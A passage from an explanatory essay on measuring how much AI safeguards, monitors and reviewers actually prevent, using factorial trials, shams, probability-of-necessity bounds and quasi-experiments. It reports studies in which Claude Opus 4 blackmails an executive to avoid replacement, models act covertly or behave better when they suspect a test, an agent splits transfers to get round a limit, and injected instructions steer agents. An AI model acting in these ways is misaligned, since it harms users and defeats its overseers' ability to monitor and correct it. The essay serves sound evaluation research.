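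| | All commands available | Only the 12 best-ranked commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Baseline | +3.7 points |
| Recovery prompt | −0.7 points | +49.3 points |

The interaction between the two parts is 46.3 points, so nearly all the benefit comes from using them together. A developer who tested each part alone would probably have discarded both.

A program that always chose the top-ranked command, without using a language model, succeeded 40% of the time, about the same as the unaided agent. So the ranking was not enough by itself, and the agent apparently needed both a good shortlist and instructions written for it.

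Asking what share of the 49 points belongs to the prompt makes little sense, because the prompt's effect depends on whether the list is already in place. Adding the prompt first loses 0.7 points, while adding it after the list gains 45.5. The Shapley value, which Shah uses to divide blame between steps, averages these two effects and gives the prompt 22 points and the list 27. This divides the credit fairly but poorly predicts what would happen if the developer removed the list and kept the prompt.

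In other systems, one part can replace another. Gupta's agents faced a one-second rate limit in 24 runs for each combination of enforced waiting and an extra turn. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 11 runs with neither, 16 with enforced waiting alone, 24 with the extra turn alone and 23 with both. The interaction is −6 runs, or −25 percentage points. The extra turn alone produced a perfect score, so adding enforced waiting could not improve it.

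Retinraj's second experiment tested two instructions and found the same pattern. One said that "exactly one" referred to the final result, not to the number of attempts. The other told agents to check whether the request had gone through and repeat it if it had not. Across two models, agents completed 10 of 288 runs with neither instruction, 276 with the first, 288 with the second and 288 with both. Many agents had apparently taken "exactly one" to mean that they mustn't try again.

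If the developer had started with the recipe and then tested the definition, the definition would have looked useless, but only because the recipe had already solved the problem. If an evaluator removes one part from a complete safeguard and sees no change, that part is unnecessary in that combination, but it might still help without the other parts.

### Shams that do something

A sham is useful only if it leaves out the part being tested without adding a new problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues also gave an agent 12 randomly chosen commands at each step, to test whether a shorter list was enough. The agent already had general recovery instructions, and its success rate fell from 54% to 25%. The random list often left out commands the agent needed. Comparing the ranked list only with this sham would make the ranking look far more useful than it is.

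Even a harmless sham can reveal a mistaken explanation. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for movement in a direction associated with attacks. They also tested whether pushing the activations the other way could stop an attack. To create the push, they added artificial tokens to the model's input and adjusted them until the activations moved as intended. For the sham, they did the same with a random direction.

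In Qwen3-32B, the intended direction and a random direction each stopped the attacker's action and preserved the user's task in 5% of cases. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the random direction worked in 13% of cases and the intended one in at most 7%. The extra tokens probably disturbed the model regardless of the direction. An ordinary written reminder worked better, in 47% of cases for Qwen3-32B and 20% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

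The sham ruled out the intended explanation for only one of the methods that use this direction. The direction may still influence behaviour. When the researchers changed a smaller model's activations directly, without extra tokens, the best setting worked in 68% of cases, compared with none when they left the activations alone.

The researchers also compared a reminder that quoted the suspicious request with one that gave only a general warning. Quoting the request lowered the success rate of attacks by 10 to 12.5 percentage points in three larger models but raised it by 10 points in Qwen3-8B. With 40 attacks per model, each difference amounts to only four or five attacks and could be due to chance. But Qwen3-8B also did worse in other tests when the reminder quoted an attack. It seems to have followed the quoted text as if it were a new instruction.

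### Does the agent behave well because it thinks someone is watching?

A model may behave better because it believes it is being tested, which can make a safeguard look less or more effective than it is. If agents in both groups suspect a test, they may behave so well that the safeguard has little left to improve. If only the safeguard's messages reveal that somebody is watching, the treated group may improve for that reason alone, and the effect could disappear in ordinary use, where the agent may not think it is being tested.

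Models' statements suggest that believing a situation is real can greatly affect how they behave. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so the runs where the model said it was a test may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully it reasoned.

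Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the belief experimentally in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

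The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. To test whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen or remove that belief, then let the model continue. Covert actions became rarer when the model believed it was in a test and more common when it did not. The researchers concluded that awareness of testing might explain part of the training's apparent success, but the experiment did not measure how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% it caused.

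Edited reasoning may not reproduce a belief that the model would form on its own. Another approach is to change the model's activations. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues first trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code when it believed it was being tested. They knew how the model behaved when it believed this, so they could check whether their method removed the belief. Changing the activations made the model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when its input contained a clear sign of a test.

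An evaluator can combine this approach with a safeguard in a factorial design. Half the runs contain signs of a test and half don't, and within each half the evaluator randomly chooses the runs in which the safeguard acts. Suppose the safeguard lowers the rate of bad behaviour from 30% to 10% in runs without signs of a test, and from 6% to 4% in runs with them. A trial that used only runs with signs of a test would find an effect of 2 percentage points instead of 20. If the safeguard works mainly by revealing that somebody is watching, a sham message that announces monitoring but gives no advice should work nearly as well.

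The evaluator also has to check that the signs changed what the agent believed, for example by reading its reasoning. Models don't always write down their suspicions, so an agent that never mentions testing may still suspect it. If the evaluator changes the agent's activations instead of the signs, a random direction is a useful sham, because any large disturbance might alter the agent's behaviour.

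## How much averted harm can a monitor or reviewer be credited with?

Developers often report how many actions a monitor has blocked. The number is easy to collect because the monitor logs every block, but it isn't the number of harms prevented. Some blocked actions were legitimate. Others would have failed, another safeguard would have stopped them, or the agent would have dropped the plan. A block also ends only one attempt, so the agent may reach the same result another way.

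### Attempts that would have come to nothing

Some attacks fail even without a guardrail. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return, less capable models often tried to follow the instructions but failed. A guardrail that blocked such a model would get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

*Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against hidden instructions, therefore scores attacks on this benchmark in two ways. The strict score requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details. The relaxed score also counts attempts, such as a payment to the wrong account, which gains the attacker nothing but may still cost the user money. With the standard prompt, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, partly because the agents often put off payments whose details were unclear. A defence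 can't improve on that strict score of zero, even if it blocks many attempts.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured attempted and completed violations separately. Their agents moved money in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, while another recorded them and let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41%, a rate they attribute to the version that let violations through. If both figures are right, a developer who counted every block as an averted violation would claim to have averted twice as many as happen without blocking.

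However, the gap may come from how the researchers counted violations. They used 50 requests of each kind in each version of the bank, and 41% of 50 isn't a whole number. The figure would make sense if it meant 41 completed violations in 100 runs, with both versions counted together. Since the blocking version allowed no violations, all 41 would have happened in the other version's 50 runs, a rate of 82%. Llama would then have completed violations as often as it attempted them, and the blocks would have prevented about as many as one would infer from the log. To settle the question, an evaluator needs the attempt and completion rates from the version without blocking.

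The same study shows how an agent can get around a limit. When asked to transfer $2,000, the agent made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive bank, but in the blocking bank it tried to send the full amount and failed. If an agent tried the full amount first and then split it, a filter that checked only the size of each transfer would log one successful block, even though the full $2,000 was still sent.

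### After the block

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed agents after a tool call was blocked to see how their runs ended. They tested AttriGuard, a guardrail that checks whether an agent would still make the same tool call if outside text had less influence on it. If the call matches exactly, it goes ahead. Other calls can go to further review.

The agents attempted 14 tasks under three conditions: with no added text, with text that agreed with the user, and with text that told the agent to do something the user hadn't authorised. Under each condition, they attempted each task five times with the guardrail and five times without it, so every figure in the table is out of 70 runs.

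| Added text | Unauthorised outcome, guardrail off | Unauthorised outcome, guardrail on | Authorised outcome, guardrail off | Authorised outcome, guardrail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 41 | 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 | 0 | 60 | 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | 17 | 2 | 38 | 47 |

With conflicting text, the guardrail reduced unauthorised outcomes by 21 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 43). The agent also did what the user wanted in 9 more runs, but that difference could be due to chance.

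In those 70 guarded runs, AttriGuard blocked 13 calls that would have carried out the unauthorised action and 9 that would have done what the user asked. The agent went on to complete the authorised action after 12 of the 13 unauthorised calls were blocked, but after none of the 9 legitimate ones. The guardrail may not have caused all 9 failures, since 32 of the 70 unguarded runs also ended without the authorised outcome. But a developer who reported "22 attacks blocked" would be counting the 9 blocked legitimate calls as successes.

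The guardrail's value also depends on how common conflicting text is. When no text was added, there were no unauthorised outcomes to prevent, and the agent achieved the authorised outcome in 6 fewer runs with the guardrail than without it. If the table's figures held, and every run had either conflicting text or no added text, the guardrail would reduce the number of authorised outcomes unless at least 40% of runs had conflicting text. A developer might accept that loss to prevent the unauthorised outcomes. With only 14 tasks, the true threshold could be very different.

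In a separate test on 24 constructed cases, AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones. More than half of its 200 blocks stopped something the user had permitted. Its final review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it because the automatic comparison had already allowed more of them.

An intervention can weaken the next check. The version of the software that Ahad and colleagues tested could skip its usual check of the next calls if a block had left the agent with only empty tool results. It skipped the check for 18 of 168 sensitive calls. Fifteen of the 18 did what the user had authorised or something equivalent, but two carried out the unauthorised action. Only two guarded runs in the experiment had an unauthorised outcome, so this flaw probably contributed to at least one.

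A monitor can also prevent attacks by stopping the agent from getting much done. When the researchers ran another monitor, AgentWatcher, on 200 inputs, the attack success rate fell from 16% to zero. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 60% to 28%, so the agent lost two tasks for every attack prevented.

### The probability of necessity

The AttriGuard trial shows how much unauthorised outcomes fell overall. A developer may also want to know how many of the good outcomes happened because of the safeguard. For a run that ended well after the safeguard acted, the *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that it would have ended badly otherwise. In a randomised trial, using the two potential outcomes,

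PN = P(Y0 = 0 | Y1 = 1).

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how precisely data can determine this number. In the earlier example, 82 of 100 flagged runs end well with the safeguard and 58 end well without it. Each of the 82 is either a rescue or would have recovered anyway, so PN is the number of rescues divided by 82.

Only 58 runs end well without the safeguard, so at most 58 of the 82 that end well with it would have done so anyway. The safeguard therefore rescues at least 82 − 58 = 24 runs. Since there are only 100 runs in total, at least 82 + 58 − 100 = 40 must end well either way, so the safeguard rescues at most 82 − 40 = 42. PN is between 24/82 and 42/82, or 29% to 51%.

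In general, if p1 is the success rate with the safeguard and p0 the rate without it,

max(0, p1 − p0)/p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)/p1.

The table shows the two extremes and the mix of cases in the original example. All three would produce the same results in a trial.

| Kind of run | Fewest rescues | Original example | Most rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| Fails either way | 18 | 10 | 0 |
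| Rescue | 24 | 32 | 42 |
| Disruption | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| PN | 29% | 39% | 51% |

A larger trial doesn't help us choose between these columns. It measures the 82% and the 58% more precisely, but each run still shows only one of its two outcomes, so we still can't tell how the two groups of successes overlap. Tian and Pearl proved that the bounds are *sharp*, meaning nobody can tighten them without more assumptions or another kind of data.

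One possible assumption is *monotonicity*, meaning here that the safeguard never disrupts a run that would have ended well. Only the column with 24 rescues fits this assumption, so PN is exactly 29%. That is the least credit the safeguard can get, because the net gain is fixed at 24 runs and every disruption would have to be offset by another rescue. Monotonicity would be a poor assumption for most of the safeguards discussed so far, since studies that looked for disruptions usually found some.

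Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. That increase guarantees that the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, is above 50%, or "more probable than not". A safeguard often can't meet that standard. If agents recover unaided more than half the time, no safeguard can double the recovery rate, so success rates alone can't show that it probably caused a given recovery.

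The range is much narrower when nearly every treated run ends well. In runs with conflicting text, 68 of 70 avoided the unauthorised outcome with AttriGuard and 53 of 70 did so without it. Taken at face value, these figures imply that AttriGuard rescued between 15 and 17 runs. That is 22% to 25% of the 68 good outcomes with the guardrail, but 88% to 100% of the 17 bad outcomes expected without it. The same result can therefore be described as causing about a quarter of the good outcomes or preventing nearly all the bad ones. The main uncertainty here comes from the small sample, so a larger trial would help.

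### Narrowing the range

An evaluator can sometimes tighten the bounds by analysing different kinds of runs separately, as Kuroki and Cai (2012) proposed in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*. In a hypothetical example, the 100 flagged runs are split evenly between easy and hard tasks. On the easy tasks, 44 of 50 runs end well with the safeguard and 48 without it. On the hard tasks, 38 of 50 end well with it and 10 without it. The totals are still 82 and 58.

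The easy tasks can include at most 2 rescues, because only 2 of them fail without the safeguard. The hard tasks must include between 28 and 38. The total is therefore 28 to 40 rescues, so PN lies between 34% and 49% instead of between 29% and 51%. The lower bound rises because the safeguard does damage on the easy tasks, which the overall average hid.

The improvement may be modest. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which this method lowered the upper bound on the share of patients for whom the cause made the difference from 23.7% to 16.8%, while the lower bound stayed at zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another can also rule out some mixes of cases.

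Combining a trial with records of ordinary use can help more. Suppose a reviewer chooses half of all flagged runs to intervene in. Of every 100 flagged runs, the 50 left alone all end well, and so do 40 of the 50 the reviewer helps. The trial showed that 58 of 100 runs would end well if nobody intervened. The runs left alone account for 50 of those, so only 8 of the helped runs would have ended well anyway. At least 32 of the reviewer's 40 successes are therefore rescues, and PN is at least 80%.

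Neither source could show this alone, because the trial contains no information about which runs the reviewer would choose, and the records don't show what would have happened without help. Tian and Pearl illustrate the same point with an invented lawsuit over a drug. The drug trial alone shows only that the drug caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among people who took it, but adding records of who chose to take it raises that minimum to 100%. The argument requires the trial and the records to describe the same population. If the tasks have become easier since the trial, for example, the reviewer will get credit for rescues that never happened.

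If replay is exact, an evaluator can skip the bounds and count rescues by continuing each run both ways.

### Stepping in when nobody needs help

The reviewer in that example chose well, but Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistants Overassist* that language models often don't. The researchers had a small model, the "student", solve 1,500 maths problems, debugging tasks and brain teasers, and recorded its reasoning and answers. A second model, the "teacher", then read the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send one message. If it sent a message, the student continued from that point.

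Four teacher models intervened in 90% of cases overall. On problems the student had solved unaided, GPT-5.2 intervened 98% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 100% of the time. Both typically did so before seeing 100 characters, when there was little evidence of trouble. Telling the teachers to intervene only if truly necessary produced similar results.

Among the cases with an intervention, 25.5% of answers went from wrong to right, 5.4% went from right to wrong, and the other 69% stayed right or stayed wrong. The student had solved 43% of all the problems unaided. If that rate also applied to the cases with an intervention, about 63% of the answers were right afterwards, and the teachers had rescued only about 40% of those. The student would have reached the rest alone, but a log of the teachers' work would list them all as interventions followed by correct answers.

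Even the 40% is uncertain, because the researchers didn't continue the same reasoning without a message to see how often answers changed by chance.

When the teachers were given the student's complete reasoning and told whether the answer was right, they intervened in 54% of all cases but in less than 3% of the cases the student had got right. Disruptions fell to 1.2%. This suggests that the teachers had intervened needlessly mainly because they didn't have information about how the student would finish. A monitor working during a run also lacks that information.

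The researchers also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. The student had solved only six of these unaided, so the comparison is small. On those six, people who saw the reasoning piece by piece intervened 37% of the time, compared with 72% for the models. With full information, the models stopped intervening, but people still did so 40% of the time. Some praised or confirmed a correct answer, and others pointed out a faulty step that hadn't affected the result. Such comments may be useful to a student, but they can't be credited with preventing a wrong answer.

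### What would the car have done?

Companies that test self-driving cars have faced the same problem for years. A trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when something looks dangerous, so nobody sees what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo used simulation to estimate this for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019.

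The simulation starts from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data just before the takeover. Waymo runs the software version that was driving that day and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. If the simulated car never overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, Waymo counts the result as no contact.

An overlap doesn't necessarily mean a crash, because other people would have reacted. In one of the paper's examples, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. If the simulated car keeps slowing, the recorded car behind it appears to hit it from behind, although a real driver would have braked. In such cases, Waymo replaces the other vehicle's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

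More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but that figure counts every time automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of those had to do with safety. In 27 cases, the simulation predicted a contact that the driver had avoided. In two others, a real contact happened after the takeover, but the simulation predicted a somewhat worse one without it. These are the paper's 29 simulated contacts, which it reports alongside 18 actual ones. Five of the 29 were serious enough that an airbag would probably have gone off, and Waymo expected none to cause severe injuries.

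Counting takeovers as averted crashes would therefore have exaggerated the drivers' contribution about a thousandfold. But the count of 29 simulated collisions is only as reliable as the simulator. In the simulated head-on collision, a car travelling the wrong way hits the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. The simulation assumes that the other driver, whom Waymo judged to be badly impaired or tired, would have done nothing to avoid the crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some harmless simulations might have ended in a crash if another driver had been distracted.

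Their model gave each road user a single reaction to a given situation, so it can miss rare accidents. If each of 1,000 takeovers had a 1% chance that another driver would have been looking away and hit the car, then on average ten would have ended in a collision without the takeovers. A simulator that always gives the other driver a typical reaction would show none. The researchers suggest assigning probabilities to several possible reactions instead, though this is more complicated.

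Waymo checks its simulator against reality where it can, by running the same software on a test track and in simulation to see whether the outcomes match (*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 2022). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready.

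Newer simulators can explore larger departures from what happened. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that generates camera images and laser measurements for routes the car never drove. It can simulate, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce broken images when the new route strays too far from the original. But realistic images aren't evidence that the other simulated drivers behave as real ones would have.

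Simulations of language models can also be badly wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after a model's release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time. But GPT-5.4 engaged in one kind, "calculator hacking", 21 times as often as predicted. An evaluator who used such an underestimate as the rate of harm without a monitor would give the monitor far too little credit, and an equally large overestimate would give it far too much.

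### Two layers and one averted harm

Most deployed agents have several safeguards, and more than one may be able to stop the same action. For example, an agent might attempt 100 harmful actions, with a monitor that checks each one and a human reviewer who sees whatever the monitor lets through. Either safeguard could stop the same 75. Only the monitor would catch another 15, only the reviewer would catch 5, and neither would catch the last 5.

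With both in place, 5 of the 100 harmful actions succeed. With neither, all 100 succeed, so together they avert 95. The share credited to each depends on which is removed first.

| Order of removal | Monitor's credit | Reviewer's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor first, then reviewer | 15 | 80 |
| Reviewer first, then monitor | 90 | 5 |

Removing the monitor first raises successful harms only from 5 to 20, because the reviewer still catches 80 actions. Removing the reviewer as well lets those 80 through. If the reviewer is removed first instead, it seems to contribute almost nothing and the monitor almost everything.

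The logs would show 90 blocks for the monitor and 5 for the reviewer because the monitor acts first. If the reviewer saw every action first, the logs would show 80 blocks for the reviewer and 15 for the monitor, although their ability to spot harm would be the same.

The probability of necessity doesn't resolve this. For the 75 actions that either safeguard could stop, removing only one changes nothing, so neither is necessary, even though the two together prevented the harm. Only the other 20 of the 95 averted harms depended on one particular safeguard. Tian and Pearl warn that the measure is too crude for processes with several stages, because it ignores the steps between cause and effect.

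The right figure depends on the decision it will inform. A developer who drops the monitor and keeps the reviewer should expect 15 more harmful actions to succeed. A developer who adds the monitor to an unprotected agent should expect it to stop 90. The Shapley value credits the monitor with 52.5 and the reviewer with 42.5, so it doesn't predict the result of either decision.

The agent's own restraint is another layer. If a new model attempts only 20 of the 100 harmful actions, in the same proportions, removing the monitor would let through 3 more instead of 15, so the same monitor would avert less harm.

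Safeguards can also affect each other. A reviewer who trusts the monitor may read quickly, then take more care once the monitor is removed. If the reviewer then caught 90 of the 100 actions instead of 80, removing the monitor would add only 5 successful harms. A trial that switched the monitor off without telling the reviewer would overstate how much the monitor prevents, because the reviewer would still be reading quickly.

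## What can be learned when the safeguard was never withheld?

Developers introduce many safeguards without a trial, switching them on for every run on the same day, which leaves no control group. An evaluator can instead use earlier runs, runs from another product, or runs that only just failed to trigger the safeguard. Each of these can stand in for a control group, but only under an assumption that randomisation would have made unnecessary.

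### Six months of job interviews

The recruitment firm micro1 uses a voice-and-video agent called Zara to interview job candidates. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, rating nine aspects such as audio quality, delays and the structure of the conversation. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) asked whether the agent became more reliable and whether this evaluation programme caused any improvement.

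The average raw score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but this doesn't show that the agent's work stayed the same, because the mix of reviewers changed. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch. Within the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, so B's arrival lowered the average regardless of what the agent did.

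Because the two reviewers overlapped in nine batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the gap between their scores and remove it. From 9 May to 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the new mix of reviewers lowered the unadjusted score by 0.34, which hid most of the improvement. Over the whole period, the adjusted score rose by 0.53. Reviewer A's scores alone show a similar trend, which supports the adjustment.

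The overall score also hid a temporary rise in critical failures, such as video badly out of sync with the sound. The adjusted rate of these failures climbed from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. B reported fewer critical failures than A, so B wasn't simply the harsher reviewer.

Updating a language model that scores runs can cause the same confusion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of AI-written medical notes in which changing only the judge model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Rescoring a fixed set of old cases after each update can reveal such a shift.

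The agent's performance also changed when the firm had released nothing. micro1 made three releases that could affect behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, but the largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the vendor may have updated the model under the same name, or different people may have applied for jobs. The April release may also have taken several weeks to show its full effect. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether performance had changed by as much as it did with the biggest release. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

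Support tickets were a second source of evidence, independent of the reviewers. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's improvement, because the number of interview tickets didn't fall. Technical tickets grew by about 15% a month, and if an unrelated fault caused that growth, the ratio would have fallen even if the agent hadn't improved. But the number of interviews also grew, and tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The tickets therefore support the reviewers' finding that the agent improved, but not the size of the improvement they found.

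Zhang and Esposito still decline to credit the evaluation programme. It covered the agent throughout, and nobody varied how intensively it ran, so there is nothing to compare it with. No entry in the code-change log cites a reviewer's finding. About 63% of the changes came within a week after reviewers signed off on a batch, but chance alone would produce 67%. The programme may still have prompted changes, because this timing test detected the link only 37% of the time in a simulation where every change responded to a finding. To measure the programme's effect better, a firm would need to record which finding prompted each repair and deliberately vary how much it evaluates.

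### Before and after

The simplest design compares runs from before and after the safeguard was installed, and assumes that nothing else changed. Suppose micro1 had installed a guardrail on 25 May. A comparison of adjusted scores before and after that date would have attributed the jump of 0.34 standard deviations to the guardrail, even though the jump happened without one. If a firm installs a safeguard because of an unusually bad week, regression to the mean adds to the apparent benefit.

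A gradual trend can also mislead. If an agent's failure rate is 12% in week 1 and falls by half a percentage point every week, it averages 10.25% over the first eight weeks and 6.25% over the next eight. A useless safeguard introduced after week 8 would therefore seem to have cut the failure rate by 4 percentage points.

An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing later results with the projection. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of methods in public health, describes the usual model:

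Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X.

Y is the outcome, T the time since the start, and T₀ the time the safeguard arrived. X is 0 before T₀ and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ the jump when the safeguard arrives, and β₃ the change in the trend. In the example, β₂ and β₃ are both zero, which is correct.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places. They estimate from 59 months of data that hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11% when the ban began. They advise researchers to decide in advance whether they expect a sudden shift or a change in trend, since choosing whichever fits best can make chance variation look like an effect.

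The method assumes that the old trend would have continued. A vendor's update to the agent's model in the week the safeguard was introduced would break that assumption, and collecting more data wouldn't help. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest withdrawing the intervention to see whether the effect reverses, which is much easier with a guardrail than with a smoking ban. If the developer switches the guardrail on and off several times, a single model update can't explain the whole pattern.

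### Borrowing a trend from elsewhere

A difference-in-differences design uses another product to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose a coding agent's failure rate falls from 12% to 7% after it gets a guardrail. Over the same months, the failure rate of a customer-service agent built on the same model, but without the guardrail, falls from 15% to 12%. The guardrail's estimated effect is (7 − 12) − (12 − 15) = −2 percentage points.

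Without the guardrail, the two agents would need to have improved by the same amount, though their failure rates can differ. That may well be false, since a model update can improve coding far more than customer service. The comparison product must also not have received the change under study. Zhang and Esposito compared Zara with its pre-release version around the July 16 release and got a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. But the pre-release version receives every change first, so it wasn't an unaffected comparison.

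When a safeguard reaches different groups at different times, the groups still waiting can serve as controls for those that already have it. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied a hospital alert for patients whose condition may be getting worse. It went live in one unit in January 2021, a second in May and two more in October. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study of such an alert in six hospital units, specifies a formal version of this staggered rollout, called a stepped wedge.

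Staggering works only if the order is unrelated to how the groups would have changed anyway. If the team with the worst failures gets a guardrail first, its failures may fall the most simply because they started highest. Choosing the order at random solves this. A harder problem arises when all the groups share one agent. Zhang and Esposito point out that staggering an evaluation programme across customers wouldn't work, because any repair it prompted would reach every customer at once. A guardrail that the developer can switch on separately for each team avoids this problem.

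Many developers already stagger their rollouts for safety. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which each new policy first runs in shadow mode, then blocks actions in a limited rollout, and then becomes fully active. If the developer chose the traffic for the limited rollout at random and kept shadow mode running on the rest, the rollout would also serve as a randomized trial of the policy.

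### Just below and just above the threshold

Even a safeguard that is always on usually doesn't act on every run, because its trigger has a cutoff. Suppose a monitor gives each run a single risk score from 0 to 100 and sends guidance if the score is at least 80. A run that scores 81 is much like one that scores 79, but only the first gets guidance. A regression discontinuity design compares runs on either side of the cutoff to estimate the effect of guidance at that point. The table shows invented results for 2,400 runs, with 400 in each band.

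| Risk score | Guidance | Runs that end well |
|---|---|---|
| 74 to 76 | No | 66% |
| 76 to 78 | No | 64% |
| 78 to 80 | No | 62% |
| 80 to 82 | Yes | 70% |
| 82 to 84 | Yes | 68% |
| 84 to 86 | Yes | 66% |

Runs with guidance succeed 68% of the time, compared with 64% for runs without it. This 4-point difference understates the effect, because the runs with guidance were riskier to begin with. On both sides of the cutoff, the success rate falls by 1 percentage point for each additional point of risk score. Extending the two trend lines to the cutoff score of 80 gives success rates of 61% without guidance and 71% with it, so the effect there is 10 percentage points. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, even with 2,400 runs.

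The design assumes that only the safeguard changes at the cutoff. If the run also switches to a stronger model at a score of 80, the 10 points include the effect of that switch.

Researchers have applied the design to AI systems that monitor people. Gallo and colleagues studied a hospital alert that went to a patient's nurse and doctor when a risk score reached 65, and called for a team meeting. At that cutoff, the alert and meeting reduced emergency-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, taken together, by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). This estimate used patients within 7 points of the cutoff. When the researchers added patients more than 9 points away, the interval included zero.

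Facebook uses a classifier to score how likely a comment is to be incitement to violence. It hides comments that score above one cutoff and deletes those above a higher one. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million comments. Some comments above the deletion cutoff were not deleted, and moderators deleted some below it after users reported them. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later rule-breaking at the cutoff by the jump in the probability of deletion, an approach called a *fuzzy* design.

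Among users without recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the following week by 0.12 per user, about half the average of 0.23 for users whose comments fell just below the deletion cutoff. The system typically hides comments just below that cutoff, so the result measures what deletion adds to hiding. Hiding had no detectable effect at its own cutoff.

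A cutoff can also show whether human reviewers act on a flag. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, found that Wikipedia editors were more likely to undo an edit if software had flagged it as probably damaging. Other editors were also less likely to reverse that decision, which suggests the flags didn't just make people careless.

These results may not hold far from the cutoff. Gallo and colleagues note that doctors may recognise the sickest patients without an alert, while patients at low risk have little to gain from one. Guidance might do nothing for an agent with a score of 98 because the run can no longer recover, or it might help most there. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets the estimate as the effect of moving the cutoff slightly. In the invented example, that estimate would help a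 developer decide whether to lower the cutoff from 80 to 79, but not whether to remove the monitor.

### When an alert changes the next score

Many monitors score a run repeatedly. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how using each run's highest score can go wrong. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score, from software that updated the scores every 15 minutes.

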